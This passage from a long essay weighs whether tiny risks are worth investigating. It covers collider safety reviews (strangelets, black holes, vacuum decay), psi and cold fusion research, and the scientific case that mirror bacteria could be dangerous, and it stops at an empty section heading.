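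The second fear is that a collider could create a tiny black hole. Physicists expected any black hole it made to evaporate immediately by a process Stephen Hawking had predicted. Critics grew more uneasy when two theorists suggested using the LHC to test Hawking's prediction, since that meant nobody yet knew for certain that it was right.

The third is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light, and life apparently could not exist in the universe it left behind.

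### The argument from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding with the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many of them with much more energy than a collider can produce. If such collisions were dangerous, they should already have destroyed many of these objects. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this argument in 1983, about vacuum decay. It resembles Rutherford's remark about the ancient planet, except that physicists can count the natural collisions and compare them with those in a collider.

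The Earth's survival is poor evidence that high-energy collisions are harmless, because people can observe only a planet that has survived. Suppose collisions destroy 99% of inhabited planets. Everyone on the remaining 1% looks back on billions of years without a disaster, just as they would if collisions were harmless, so the observation has a likelihood ratio of 1. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect. It also means that years of safe running at RHIC and the LHC cannot show that the machines were safe to switch on.

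Physicists therefore use evidence from the Moon and the stars. If a strangelet had consumed the Moon, people might still be here to observe it. The Moon also has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays hit its surface directly. But a strangelet made this way would be moving fast and might pass through the Moon without interacting, whereas one made in a head-on collision inside a machine could be nearly at rest. A second group of physicists so considered cosmic rays colliding with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions made, newly forming stars would absorb them, and the stars would explode. Astronomers do not see enough exploding stars for this to happen often.

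We could never see a star destroyed by vacuum decay, because the destruction would reach us at the same moment as the light from it. The survival of the stars we can see is therefore no evidence that vacuum decay is rare. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests they are rare. Ord and colleagues report that, after correcting for observer selection, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. By then, RHIC had been running for five years on a safety case that failed to account for observer selection.

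### What the RHIC reviews claimed, and Kent's objections

Two groups reviewed the strangelet danger before RHIC started. Wit Busza and three colleagues wrote Brookhaven's review and used the Moon's survival as evidence. Arnon Dar and two colleagues at CERN used exploding stars. Kent gives both groups' upper limits on the probability of a catastrophe over ten years of running, and multiplies the limits by a world population of 6 billion to get expected deaths. Some of the limits depend on more cautious assumptions than others. The table applies his method to all five limits.

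| Argument | Upper limit on the probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths if the risk were that high |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, more cautious | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Exploding stars, rapid destruction | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Exploding stars, destruction over a billion years | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |

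The Moon figures come from the revised version of the Brookhaven review. In the first version, the most cautious limit was 1 in 10,000, which Busza's group described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew the description, refined the calculation and declined to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Dar's group had written that its main limit, 2 in 100 million per decade, made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years, but a risk at that limit adds up to one expected catastrophe over that period.

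Kent suggests how capable physicists could have made such a mistake. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon would have encountered at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets in its lifetime. Surviving them all would be practically impossible, so the Moon's existence rules out near-certain disaster. But if the risk were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have encountered only one dangerous strangelet on average, and would have had a 37% chance of encountering none. Its survival would be only 2.7 times as likely if there were no danger at all, so it is weak evidence against a risk that small.

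This limits how small a risk the Moon's survival can rule out. If the true risk were ten times the limit, the Moon would have had only a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving, so its survival is excellent evidence against a risk that large. But the Moon would have had a 99% chance of surviving if the true risk were a hundredth of the limit, so its survival is almost no evidence against a risk that small. Further observation of the Moon can't change this, because the Moon has existed for only 4.5 billion years.

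Kent mainly objects that even the middle figures are too high. He doubts that the US government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and thinks a risk with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad. He also compares the limits with British rules for nuclear waste, which allow at most a one in a million chance per year of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to 6 billion people gives a maximum acceptable risk of about one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year. If future generations count equally and humanity could last a billion years, the maximum falls to 10⁻²². Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, but did not explain how else to compare a small chance of killing everyone with a large chance of killing a few.

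Some officials proposed accepting any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, which Kent puts at about one in a billion per year. He replies that a company killing 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

Kent's arithmetic is right, but the table gives only upper limits, and the real risk could be zero, as he acknowledges. He also sets aside the theoretical arguments against strangelets, which Busza's group considered sufficient on their own. Someone who put the chance that the theorists were wrong about strangelets at only 1 in 10,000 could multiply the 120 deaths by that figure and get 0.012. Kent's warning about this step is sound, because the limits rely on theory too. If physicists are wrong about strange matter, they may also be wrong about what cosmic rays would have done to the Moon.

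### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turn this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. People deciding whether to run an experiment need P(X), which includes the possibility that it isn't. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Then

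P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The probability of catastrophe is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. The total would hardly change if the report's figure were one in a trillion. Bethe's "simply impossible" sets the probability to zero only if his argument is sound, so the risk that the argument is wrong and a catastrophe occurs remains.

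Nobody knows exactly how often scientific arguments fail, but Ord and colleagues collect some evidence. In one analysis of the biomedical literature, an estimated 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading ones do. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. For more than 30 years biologists believed humans had 48 chromosomes, when the number is 46.

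The most relevant example is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers at Los Alamos were experts who knew that lives depended on their yield estimate. They expected 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had ignored the contribution of lithium-7, one of its ingredients. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

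Safety reviews of colliders are also long. The argument from exploding stars has about 30 steps. Even if each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing one. Critics also make mistakes. Kent's paper overstated the most cautious Brookhaven limit by a factor of two, and he did not correct the error until 2015.

These error rates show that P(not A), the probability that the argument is flawed, is rarely tiny, but most errors do not reverse a conclusion. For example, a misprint in a safety argument does not make the experiment dangerous. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the flaw in the cosmic-ray argument, they still found that the risk was extremely small. P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, is harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows what it should be.

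"Probing the Improbable" considers an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of a catastrophe that killed everyone would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the probability of catastrophe given an unsound argument would have to be below 0.15%. The paper calls it "overly bold" to assume the probability is that low without further argument, and concludes that the LHC's safety report should not have been the last word.

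For strangelets, 0.15% doesn't seem especially bold. Even if the cosmic-ray argument failed completely, strange matter would still have to be stable, form negatively charged lumps and be produced in the collider, and theorists have separate reasons to doubt each of these. P(X|not A) is effectively the probability someone would assign to the disaster without the safety argument, and a large value needs a reason as much as a small one does.

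Ord and colleagues use a similar point to explain why their formula does not rule out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no known way it could, and refusing to drop it seems just as likely to be disastrous.

### Why independent arguments help

A second safety argument helps if it can still be right when the first one is wrong. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offer such an argument in their 2008 review of black holes at the LHC. They first argue that several different physical theories predict that small black holes evaporate. They then consider how black holes would behave if they were stable. A stable black hole made by a cosmic ray could pass straight through the Earth unless it had an electric charge to slow it down, so if black holes quickly lost their charge, the Earth's survival would not show that those made at the LHC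 are safe. Giddings and Mangano argue that black holes that do not evaporate would probably not lose their charge either.

In case that is wrong as well, their third argument is based on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, uncharged black hole. Any black hole that could consume the Earth before the end of the planet's natural life would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers still see many very old ones.

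Suppose each of the three arguments has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1 million

With P(X|not A) at 1 in 1,000, the probability of catastrophe from this source is 1 in a billion, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a single argument. But the three arguments may share an assumption. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw that undermines all of them, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 in 10,000, and the risk stays near 1 in 10 million however many similar arguments physicists add. Having a separate team repeat the calculation removes arithmetic errors, but removing a shared flaw in the theory takes a different kind of evidence, such as the measurements at Oak Ridge.

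The chance that an argument is wrong is a problem for people who refuse to investigate because the prior is tiny, as it was for the sceptic who explained belief in demons as a bias. Their arguments are usually less careful than those in a published safety review. A sceptic might put a danger at one in a trillion. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the sceptic's reasoning is flawed, and the danger has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in that case, the overall probability is about one in a million. In the first section's worked example, this raises the value of a perfect study from about $50 to nearly $50 million. Extremely low probabilities can still be justified. People are right to give a lottery ticket less than a one in a million chance of winning, because they understand how the draw works and have watched it many times.

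Advocates of investigation face a matching difficulty. Whatever its own estimate, a favourable study cannot lower the probability of catastrophe below P(X|not A) × P(not A), the chance of catastrophe if the study is unsound multiplied by the chance that it is unsound. Kent's limit of one in a quadrillion per year is therefore almost certainly out of reach. A review with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound could meet it only if the chance of catastrophe given an unsound review were below one in a trillion, and anyone already that confident would have little need for a review.

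### Could the studies have stopped anyone?

Teller raised the danger of igniting the air three years before the Trinity test, when the physicists had time to respond. They could have removed the risk entirely by not exploding the bomb. Oppenheimer thought the danger serious enough to report in person, and Compton, by Buck's account, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Bethe needed little time for his calculation. Even if he was already certain of the answer, Oppenheimer and Compton were not, and his result allowed them to continue.

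By July 1945 a warning would have been much harder to act on. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes the pressure to complete the Trinity test before President Truman began negotiating with Stalin at Potsdam. Hours before the explosion, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was annoyed at first but later decided the joke had calmed people's nerves.

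Suppose that cancelling the LHC would have wasted $10 billion. At $10 million per life, the figure American agencies commonly use, that equals 1,000 lives, the limit Ord and colleagues chose for their illustration. On those assumptions, the machine should have stayed off if the risk was above 1 in 6.5 million. With the invented error rates above, the evaporation argument alone leaves a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is too high. All three arguments together reduce it to 1 in 10 million, which is low enough, even with the shared flaw. By these numbers, the 2008 review was worth far more than it cost because it turned a decision to wait into a decision to proceed. If the evidence from white dwarfs had not ruled out dangerous black holes, the right decision would have been to wait.

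That calculation assumes that CERN would have waited, and the evidence from RHIC gives reason to doubt it. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the first Brookhaven review. When Busza's group withdrew its reassurances about the limits, Brookhaven, as far as he knew, neither asked for approval again nor told the public. The original version was still on its website in April 2003. Nobody had agreed beforehand how high a risk would stop the experiment, and the laboratories chose the physicists who assessed the risk.

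Kent suggests that governments settle an acceptable limit on the risk before anyone builds the machine, commission the risk research early, and include experts with no stake in the result. He also thinks that more theoretical work, and perhaps a series of cautious preliminary experiments, could have substantially lowered the upper limits on RHIC's risk before the full experiment. Delaying some physics by a few years would have been a much smaller loss than cancelling it, so even a modest doubt could have justified the delay.

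## Cold fusion and psychic research: the case for refusing to look

The physicists in the collider debate disagreed about the size of the risk, but they all thought it worth estimating. In two other disputes, some scientists have argued that a claim can be so improbable that nobody needs to look at the evidence for it. One dispute is about psychic effects, or psi, such as reading minds and sensing the future. The other is about cold fusion, a nuclear reaction that two chemists said in 1989 they had produced at room temperature. Neither would be a catastrophe, but people use the same argument to dismiss far-fetched dangers, and in these disputes both sides have published their arguments and researchers have since run careful experiments.

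### Reber and Alcock on psychic effects

Etzel Cardeña, a psychologist at Lund University in Sweden, published a review of psi experiments in 2018 in *American Psychologist*, the main journal of the American Psychological Association. He compared meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. According to *The Psychologist*, he concluded that psi is about as well supported as many effects that psychologists and other scientists accept.

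The psychologists Arthur Reber and James Alcock answered him in the same journal without examining his data. *Why Parapsychological Claims Cannot Be True*, their companion article for the magazine *Skeptical Inquirer*, called the data irrelevant. They compared the claims to flying pigs and argued that psi would violate four principles, which *Skeptical Inquirer*'s *From the Editor* lists as causality, time's arrow, thermodynamics and the inverse square law. A person who senses a future event would be responding to something that has not happened yet. Moving an object by thought would take energy that the brain has no known way to supply. Physical signals that spread out in all directions fall to a quarter of their strength when the distance doubles, but parapsychologists report that telepathy works as well across an ocean as across a room. If psi is impossible, every experiment that seems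 to detect it must contain a mistake, and a critic can know this without finding the mistake.

This argument is stronger than it may sound, because the four principles summarise far more observations than parapsychologists have ever made. People who rely on them are therefore not ignoring evidence. Similarly, few scientists would feel obliged to examine a new perpetual motion machine.

In *The Data Are Irrelevant*, Cardeña (2019) replied that his critics had put psi researchers in an impossible position by saying the field had failed to produce evidence while refusing to look at any. He also denied that physics rules out psi. Several eminent physicists, including the Nobel laureate Brian Josephson, have thought psi compatible with physics, and in five surveys up to 1984, between 3% and 14% of scientists called it impossible. Chemists were once sure that one element could not turn into another,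 until the discovery of radioactivity proved them wrong.

The surveys help Cardeña less than he suggests, because someone who gives psi a probability of 1 in a million would not call it impossible either. Radioactivity is also a poor parallel. Chemists accepted it because anyone with some uranium could reproduce the effect. Doubts about psi also come from outside physics. *Feeling the future*, a meta-analysis by the psychologist Daryl Bem and three colleagues who believe the evidence for psi, cites a survey of 1,188 American professors in which psychologists were more sceptical than physical scientists. The paper suggests this is because psychologists know more about how such experiments go wrong.

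Cardeña is right that his critics claim too much certainty, because they could be wrong about what physics allows. But their argument doesn't require a prior of zero. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that physics allows psi, and a 1 in 100 chance that psi exists if physics allows it. The prior is then 1 in a million, which is so low that most experiments would make almost no difference to whether we should believe in psi.

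### What a significant result means at a low prior

David Gorski, a surgeon, and Steven Novella, a neurologist, made the statistical case for refusal in a 2014 paper on clinical trials of alternative medicine. Their main example was homeopathy, which treats patients with substances so diluted that often none of the original ingredient remains. Novella (2014) writes in *Researching Magic*, where he summarises the paper, that homeopathy could work only if large parts of chemistry and physics were wrong. A trial of it is therefore very unlikely to find a useful treatment, and any positive result is probably false.

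Suppose researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one like it no more than 5% of the time, and their trial has an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that works. A significant result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05 = 16. If the prior probability that the treatment works is 1 in a million, a significant result raises it to only about 1 in 62,500.

| Prior | Probability after one significant result | After two independent ones |
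|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 80% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 20% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0016% | 0.026% |

A group of homeopathic physicians objected in *Plausibility and evidence* (2013) that doctors read the same evidence differently depending on their prior beliefs. That is true, and Bayes' rule requires it. But the rule also requires believers and sceptics to multiply their odds by the same factor. Five independent significant results in a row would raise even a prior of 1 in a million to 51%. A sceptic who ignores results no matter how many there are therefore breaks the rule.

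The five results would count for that much only if luck were the sole source of false positives. Researchers also make mistakes, leave failed experiments unpublished, choose their analysis after seeing the data, and occasionally cheat. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that faults like these would produce the whole series, its likelihood ratio cannot be more than 10. Cardeña reports that the pooled results of other researchers' repetitions of Bem's various psi experiments had only about a 1 in 100,000 probability of arising by chance. This makes luck a very unlikely explanation but does little to rule out the others.

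So a sceptic with a very low prior has good reason to ignore most psi studies, but that reason depends on how researchers ran the studies and does not apply to one in which faults are very unlikely.

### A stricter test of precognition

Bem, of Cornell University, had reported in 2011 that people could sense the future. His participants guessed which side of a screen would show an erotic picture, and a random device chose the side. They were right 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Sceptics and believers, including Bem, later agreed on a stricter way to run the experiment. The software sent every result straight to a repository that tracked all changes, so nobody could remove an unfavourable one unnoticed.

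*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol of the transparent psi* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) describes three studies that used these procedures, with 26,483 participants in all. The researchers also ran the experiment with guesses from a random number generator, to check whether the procedure itself produced spurious hits.

| Study | Guesses | Correct |
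|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% |
| 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% |
| 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% |

People in the first study guessed slightly worse than chance. The researchers predicted that the next group would too, and it did, by a margin that luck alone would produce about 1.3% of the time. Many scientists would have published that as a discovery, but the researchers ran a larger study, and the effect disappeared. They concluded that the second result was more plausibly a fault or a fluke than a psychic effect, although they have not found its source.

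The third study was big enough that it would probably have detected an effect a tenth the size of Bem's. It had almost no value for Reber and Alcock, who could say they had known the answer all along, but it had more for people who took Bem's result seriously. Some parapsychologists can still dismiss the result because they believe that a sceptical experimenter can suppress psychic effects. If they are right, outsiders' experiments should be expected to fail whether or not psi exists, so these parapsychologists could learn nothing from them.

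### Price's reputation trap

*Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price 2022) defends investigating disreputable subjects. Huw Price, a philosopher of science, helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn. While they were planning the centre in 2012, Price remarked that some of the subjects they wanted to study seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered, because scientists might be neglecting serious risks that had a bad reputation. The founders hoped that Cambridge's good name would make such subjects respectable for long enough to find out which ones deserved attention.

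They did not expect most far-fetched ideas to be right, and in a later grant application they acknowledged that far more fringe proposals have failed than have been vindicated. Scientists usually work out which ideas are right in the end. A delay of some decades seldom matters much, but it could be disastrous if the idea is a warning about a catastrophe.

Price calls a subject a "reputation trap" when its bad name spreads to anyone who examines it with an open mind. Asteroid researchers faced a milder version, the "giggle factor". Price's main example is cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons passed an electric current through a cell containing palladium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing. Physicists had strong reasons to doubt this. Nuclei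 repel one another, and at room temperature they move much too slowly to get close enough to fuse. Fusion on that scale should also have released dangerous numbers of neutrons. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result and failed.

Price accepts that this justified rejecting the claim provisionally, but he objects to how most scientists treated the researchers who continued to report positive results. They ignored the new results on the grounds that cold fusion was pseudoscience, and their evidence for that was the failure of the attempts to repeat it in 1989. That reasoning is circular, since the new results came from attempts to repeat it that had apparently succeeded. The chief scientist at a US Navy laboratory recalled that people considered such work "a career ender". In 2021 an American energy research agency described the resulting stalemate, in which researchers needed convincing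 evidence to get enough money and needed the money to produce that evidence.

A field's bad reputation is good evidence against its claims as long as it reflects failed experiments. It is much weaker evidence once it determines which experiments people run and publish, because mainstream journals would then contain no successes whether or not the effect was real. But that explanation for the lack of published successes is less convincing when the claim is about cheap energy, because a company with a working reactor could sell heat without anyone's approval.

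Price's other argument is about the consequences of mistakes. He wrote in 2015 that there was "very little cost to a false positive", meaning some time and money spent on a dead end, but that missing a source of clean energy might be a huge loss. He follows the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that people already set their standards of evidence by what is at stake. Emergency rooms examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, to avoid sending home someone who is. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

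In 2016 a *New Scientist* editorial said there was "no compelling reason to think cold fusion will work". Price replied that a captain should not wait for compelling evidence of icebergs before slowing down. He suggested that anyone who gave cold fusion at least a 5% chance should agree that it deserved serious attention. That is a high threshold, since the first section described how a study could be worth its cost at a prior thousands of times lower. But it also matters whether 5% was a reasonable estimate, and Price's own forecasts give reason to doubt that it was.

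### Rossi's reactor and Price's bets

Price became interested in cold fusion in 2011, when an Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi, claimed to have built a cold fusion reactor that produced useful amounts of heat. That year a team of physicists in Italy also reported particles travelling faster than light. Price bet a physicist friend a dinner on which claim would hold up. The friend chose the particles, because respectable scientists had measured them. Price chose Rossi, because he thought a new way to release energy that nuclei certainly contain would upset physics less than breaking the speed of light. A loose optical cable turned out to have caused the faster-than-light measurement.

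By 2015 Price thought Rossi was doing well. Swedish and Italian physicists had tested his device, once for a month, and reported more heat than chemical reactions could produce. Price wrote that fraud or a persistent measuring error was possible but seemed increasingly unlikely. The expert appointed to assess a year-long trial of a larger reactor then gave it a glowing report. Rossi's American backers did not believe the report and refused to pay the $89 million he said they owed him. He sued them, and the two sides settled out of court in 2017. In 2019 Price conceded that Rossi had not proved his case and said there was evidence of dishonesty, especially in his dealings with the backers.

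Price had also bet several critics, at long odds in his favour, that either Rossi or an American developer, Robert Godes, would have fairly convincing evidence within three years. In March 2019 he thought Godes had succeeded, because an experienced independent tester had measured several watts of excess heat. The three physicists who judged the bets disagreed, so Price lost, but they were more willing than some of his opponents to accept that the field deserved attention.

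Price's lost bet does not refute his argument, because the bet required a probability above 50% and the argument needs only 5%. But he had followed the field closely for years and had still been too optimistic about both developers. He advises outsiders to watch the colleagues nearest to the evidence and to reconsider if those colleagues change their minds. In a discredited field, though, most of those people are there because the evidence already convinced them. A 2004 panel of 18 reviewers for the US Department of Energy supports him better, because the department chose the reviewers. One found the evidence for low-energy nuclear reactions completely convincing, and five more found it somewhat convincing. Nearly all the reviewers agreed that funders should consider well-designed proposals.

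Price's latest estimate is much higher than 5%. In 2022 he gave at least an 80% probability to the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company that reported large amounts of unexplained heat. He reasoned that the claims had to be true, mistaken or dishonest, and that gross error was unlikely and deception even more so. He left out how improbable the effect was to begin with. Someone with a prior of 1 in 1,000 could reach 80% only if such claims had no more than about a 1 in 4,000 chance of arising without a real effect. The chance is surely higher, since Rossi's tests had also impressed qualified physicists.

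### What Google's researchers looked for

Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, revealed in *Nature* that Google had been paying university scientists to re-examine the subject. ITER's *Cold fusion*, on the website of the international project to build a large conventional fusion reactor, puts the cost at $10 million. The researchers did three kinds of experiment:

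- They tried to pack palladium with as much deuterium as believers say the effect requires, but could not make stable samples at the highest concentrations.
- They heated nickel powders in hydrogen, a method that Italian researchers had claimed produces extra heat. Physics World reports that they built and tested several heat-measuring devices, and found no excess heat in 420 samples.
- They fired pulses of deuterium ions at palladium, following experiments from the 1990s whose authors had reported tritium, a by-product of fusion. They found no tritium. They did detect a little fusion in a related experiment, but the particles were not cold. Greshko (2019), in *Cold fusion remains elusive—but these scientists may revive the quest*, compares their energies to a temperature of more than 18 million degrees Fahrenheit.

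The researchers found no evidence of the effect that Fleischmann and Pons had claimed, but the palladium and nickel experiments should lower anyone's estimate by different amounts. Suppose that the palladium work had only a 1 in 10 chance of finding a real effect, because the samples never reached the right conditions. Someone who gave the effect a 5% chance of being real should then lower that only to 4.5%. The nickel result is much stronger evidence. If just 1% of samples produced extra heat, 420 of them would include at least one success 98.5% of the time. Finding none should lower a 5% estimate for the nickel claim to less than 0.1%, if the powders resembled those the believers used. Rossi's method grew out of the same Italian work with nickel and hydrogen.

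By Price's reasoning, the money was still well spent. If a working cold fusion reactor would be worth $10 trillion, and the study had a 1 in 10 chance of recognising a real effect, $10 million was worth spending at any prior above 1 in 100,000. The team also developed better instruments for measuring heat under extreme conditions, and the University of Maryland, which took part, counted nine peer-reviewed publications and three preprints from the study.

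### The 2025 palladium experiment

Some of the same researchers published in *Nature* again in August 2025, and their result could easily be mistaken for a vindication of cold fusion. In *Electrochemical loading enhances deuterium fusion rates in a metal target*, Chen, Maiwald and colleagues (2025) used a small particle accelerator to fire deuterium ions at a piece of palladium. Some of the ions fused with deuterium already in the metal. The researchers then used an electric current to push more deuterium into the palladium, much as Fleischmann and Pons had done. One volt had the same effect as about 800 atmospheres of pressure, according to the University of British Columbia, where the team built the machine. The added deuterium increased the fusion rate by an average of 15%.

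The experiment showed that a technique from the 1989 work can increase the rate of fusion that an accelerator has already started. It did not show fusion without fast particles, or any unexplained heat. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) notes that the process uses far more energy than it produces. More deuterium in the target gives the incoming ions more to hit, so physicists would expect some increase even if Fleischmann and Pons were completely wrong. The result therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence for their claim.

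Other research in the area has also moved towards modest uses. Berkeley Lab (2026) advertises a method that uses particles from a radioactive source to start fusion in deuterium-filled metal. Its main advantage, according to the lab, is that users can turn the radiation on and off.

### Are false alarms cheap?

Price's argument depends on false alarms costing little, which has mostly been true for cold fusion. Google's $10 million and two European Union grants worth about €9.7 million are tiny compared with the $25 billion that governments have committed to ITER.

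Alternative medicine has cost far more. Novella says Americans have spent billions of dollars through a government research centre on implausible treatments, with nothing to show for it. Small early trials tend to produce false positives, which lead to larger trials, so it can take 10 to 20 years to show that a treatment does not work. Suppose researchers test 1,000 worthless treatments at $1 million each. About 50 will look promising by chance. If each of those leads to $50 million of further trials, the original tests cost $1 billion and the follow-up costs another $2.5 billion, which Price's description of a false positive leaves out.

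Funders can avoid most of the follow-up bill by repeating each promising trial, for another $1 million, before going further. Only two or three worthless treatments should then survive, and the bill falls to about $175 million, including the repeats. Gorski and Novella's argument is therefore a stronger objection to how funders have tested implausible treatments than to testing them at all. It is strongest where basic science has already given a clear answer, as Science-Based Medicine's *Of SBM and EBM Redux, Part II* argues it has for some health claims.

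Investigating an unlikely claim can waste more than money. Trials of a worthless treatment enroll patients who could have joined better trials, and young scientists can spend years on an effect that does not exist. Some of the damage to careers comes from the reputation trap, and would shrink if colleagues stopped punishing people for studying such subjects. Google's scientists were safer than a lone researcher with a null result on a disreputable subject, because they had the protection of a famous sponsor and found other results to publish.

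Novella also warns that promoters use the existence of research to make a treatment look legitimate, whatever the research finds. Price's paper gives a good example, although he welcomes it. Google's scientists found no cold fusion, but when a Japanese boiler manufacturer announced a partnership with Clean Planet in 2021, it cited the entry of "a major US IT company" as a sign of growing interest. The Navy scientists said that Google's paper had prompted their own project. The European Union also mentions Google's work in its description of one of its grants, though it reports the null result too. If cold fusion is real, this is how a field escapes from a reputation trap, but if it is not, a careful null result helped to attract more money to a mistake.

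False alarms about catastrophes could be harder to correct than false claims about cold fusion. A company that sells cold fusion reactors eventually has to deliver heat, and Rossi's backers withheld $89 million because they did not believe he had done so. A defence against an imaginary catastrophe faces no such test, because when the catastrophe does not happen, the people who paid for the defence can conclude that it worked.

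## Mirror bacteria: a hypothetical organism judged dangerous after study

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical microbes whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Google's researchers could repeat the cold fusion experiments and look for heat, but nobody can test mirror bacteria that way, because none exist and the scientists who fear them most want nobody to make one. In 2019 the US government began paying scientists to work towards making them. Five years later some of the same scientists warned that mirror bacteria might kill people, animals and plants all over the world. The warning followed an investigation rather than an accident, and most of the scientists had expected to find that the danger was minor.

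### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules come in two versions that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Both contain the same atoms, joined in the same order, but one will not fit where the other does. Chemists call this property handedness, or chirality. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would have the opposite handedness. Given suitable food, it would live and divide like its ordinary counterpart, but it would interact very differently with other living things.

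*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, explains that existing life could not evolve into mirror life, because evolution proceeds in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. A mirror bacterium would almost certainly have to come from a laboratory. The physicists who assessed colliders could point out that cosmic rays had been causing the same kind of collisions for billions of years. Biologists have no such reassurance, because as far as anyone knows, mirror bacteria have never existed in nature.

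Individual mirror molecules are much less worrying, since they cannot reproduce. The body's enzymes do not easily break them down, so some may be useful as long-lasting drugs. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in a brief quoted by United Nations University, rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high.

### How scientists who wanted mirror cells came to oppose them

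Chemists reported the first mirror-image protein in 1992, and others at Purdue University soon pointed out that ordinary life would have no defence against an escaped mirror organism. Biologists took little notice because the organism seemed so remote, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells, recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was in the room. That year the foundation awarded two grants for work towards mirror cells, totalling nearly $4 million (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

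Also in 2019, the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biological threats, including mirror life. Esvelt grew worried, but much of the relevant science lay outside his field. In February 2022 he explained the problem over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping that Relman would spot a mistake. Relman found none, and neither did the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he consulted. By early 2024 a larger group was asking experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

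One of these experts, the immunologist Timothy Hand, was not worried at first. The immune system can make antibodies against any shape, he reasoned, so "Who cares if it's a mirror?" Then he considered that the body has to detect an invader before it makes antibodies, and that the proteins that detect it are themselves handed. His objection was right about antibodies but overlooked detection, and it took a specialist to notice. Glass also changed his mind, as did Kate Adamala, who had shared one of the 2019 grants.

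In December 2024, 38 scientists signed the *Science* paper, which came out with a 299-page technical report. Their signatures are weaker evidence than 38 independent judgments would be, because the argument had spread from Esvelt and Relman, and experts who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign. Open Philanthropy, which supported the work, was also already looking for catastrophic risks. But most of the signatories say they began as sceptics, some were giving up a project they had looked forward to for years, and Adamala had no obvious selfish motive.

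### The findings of the 2024 assessment

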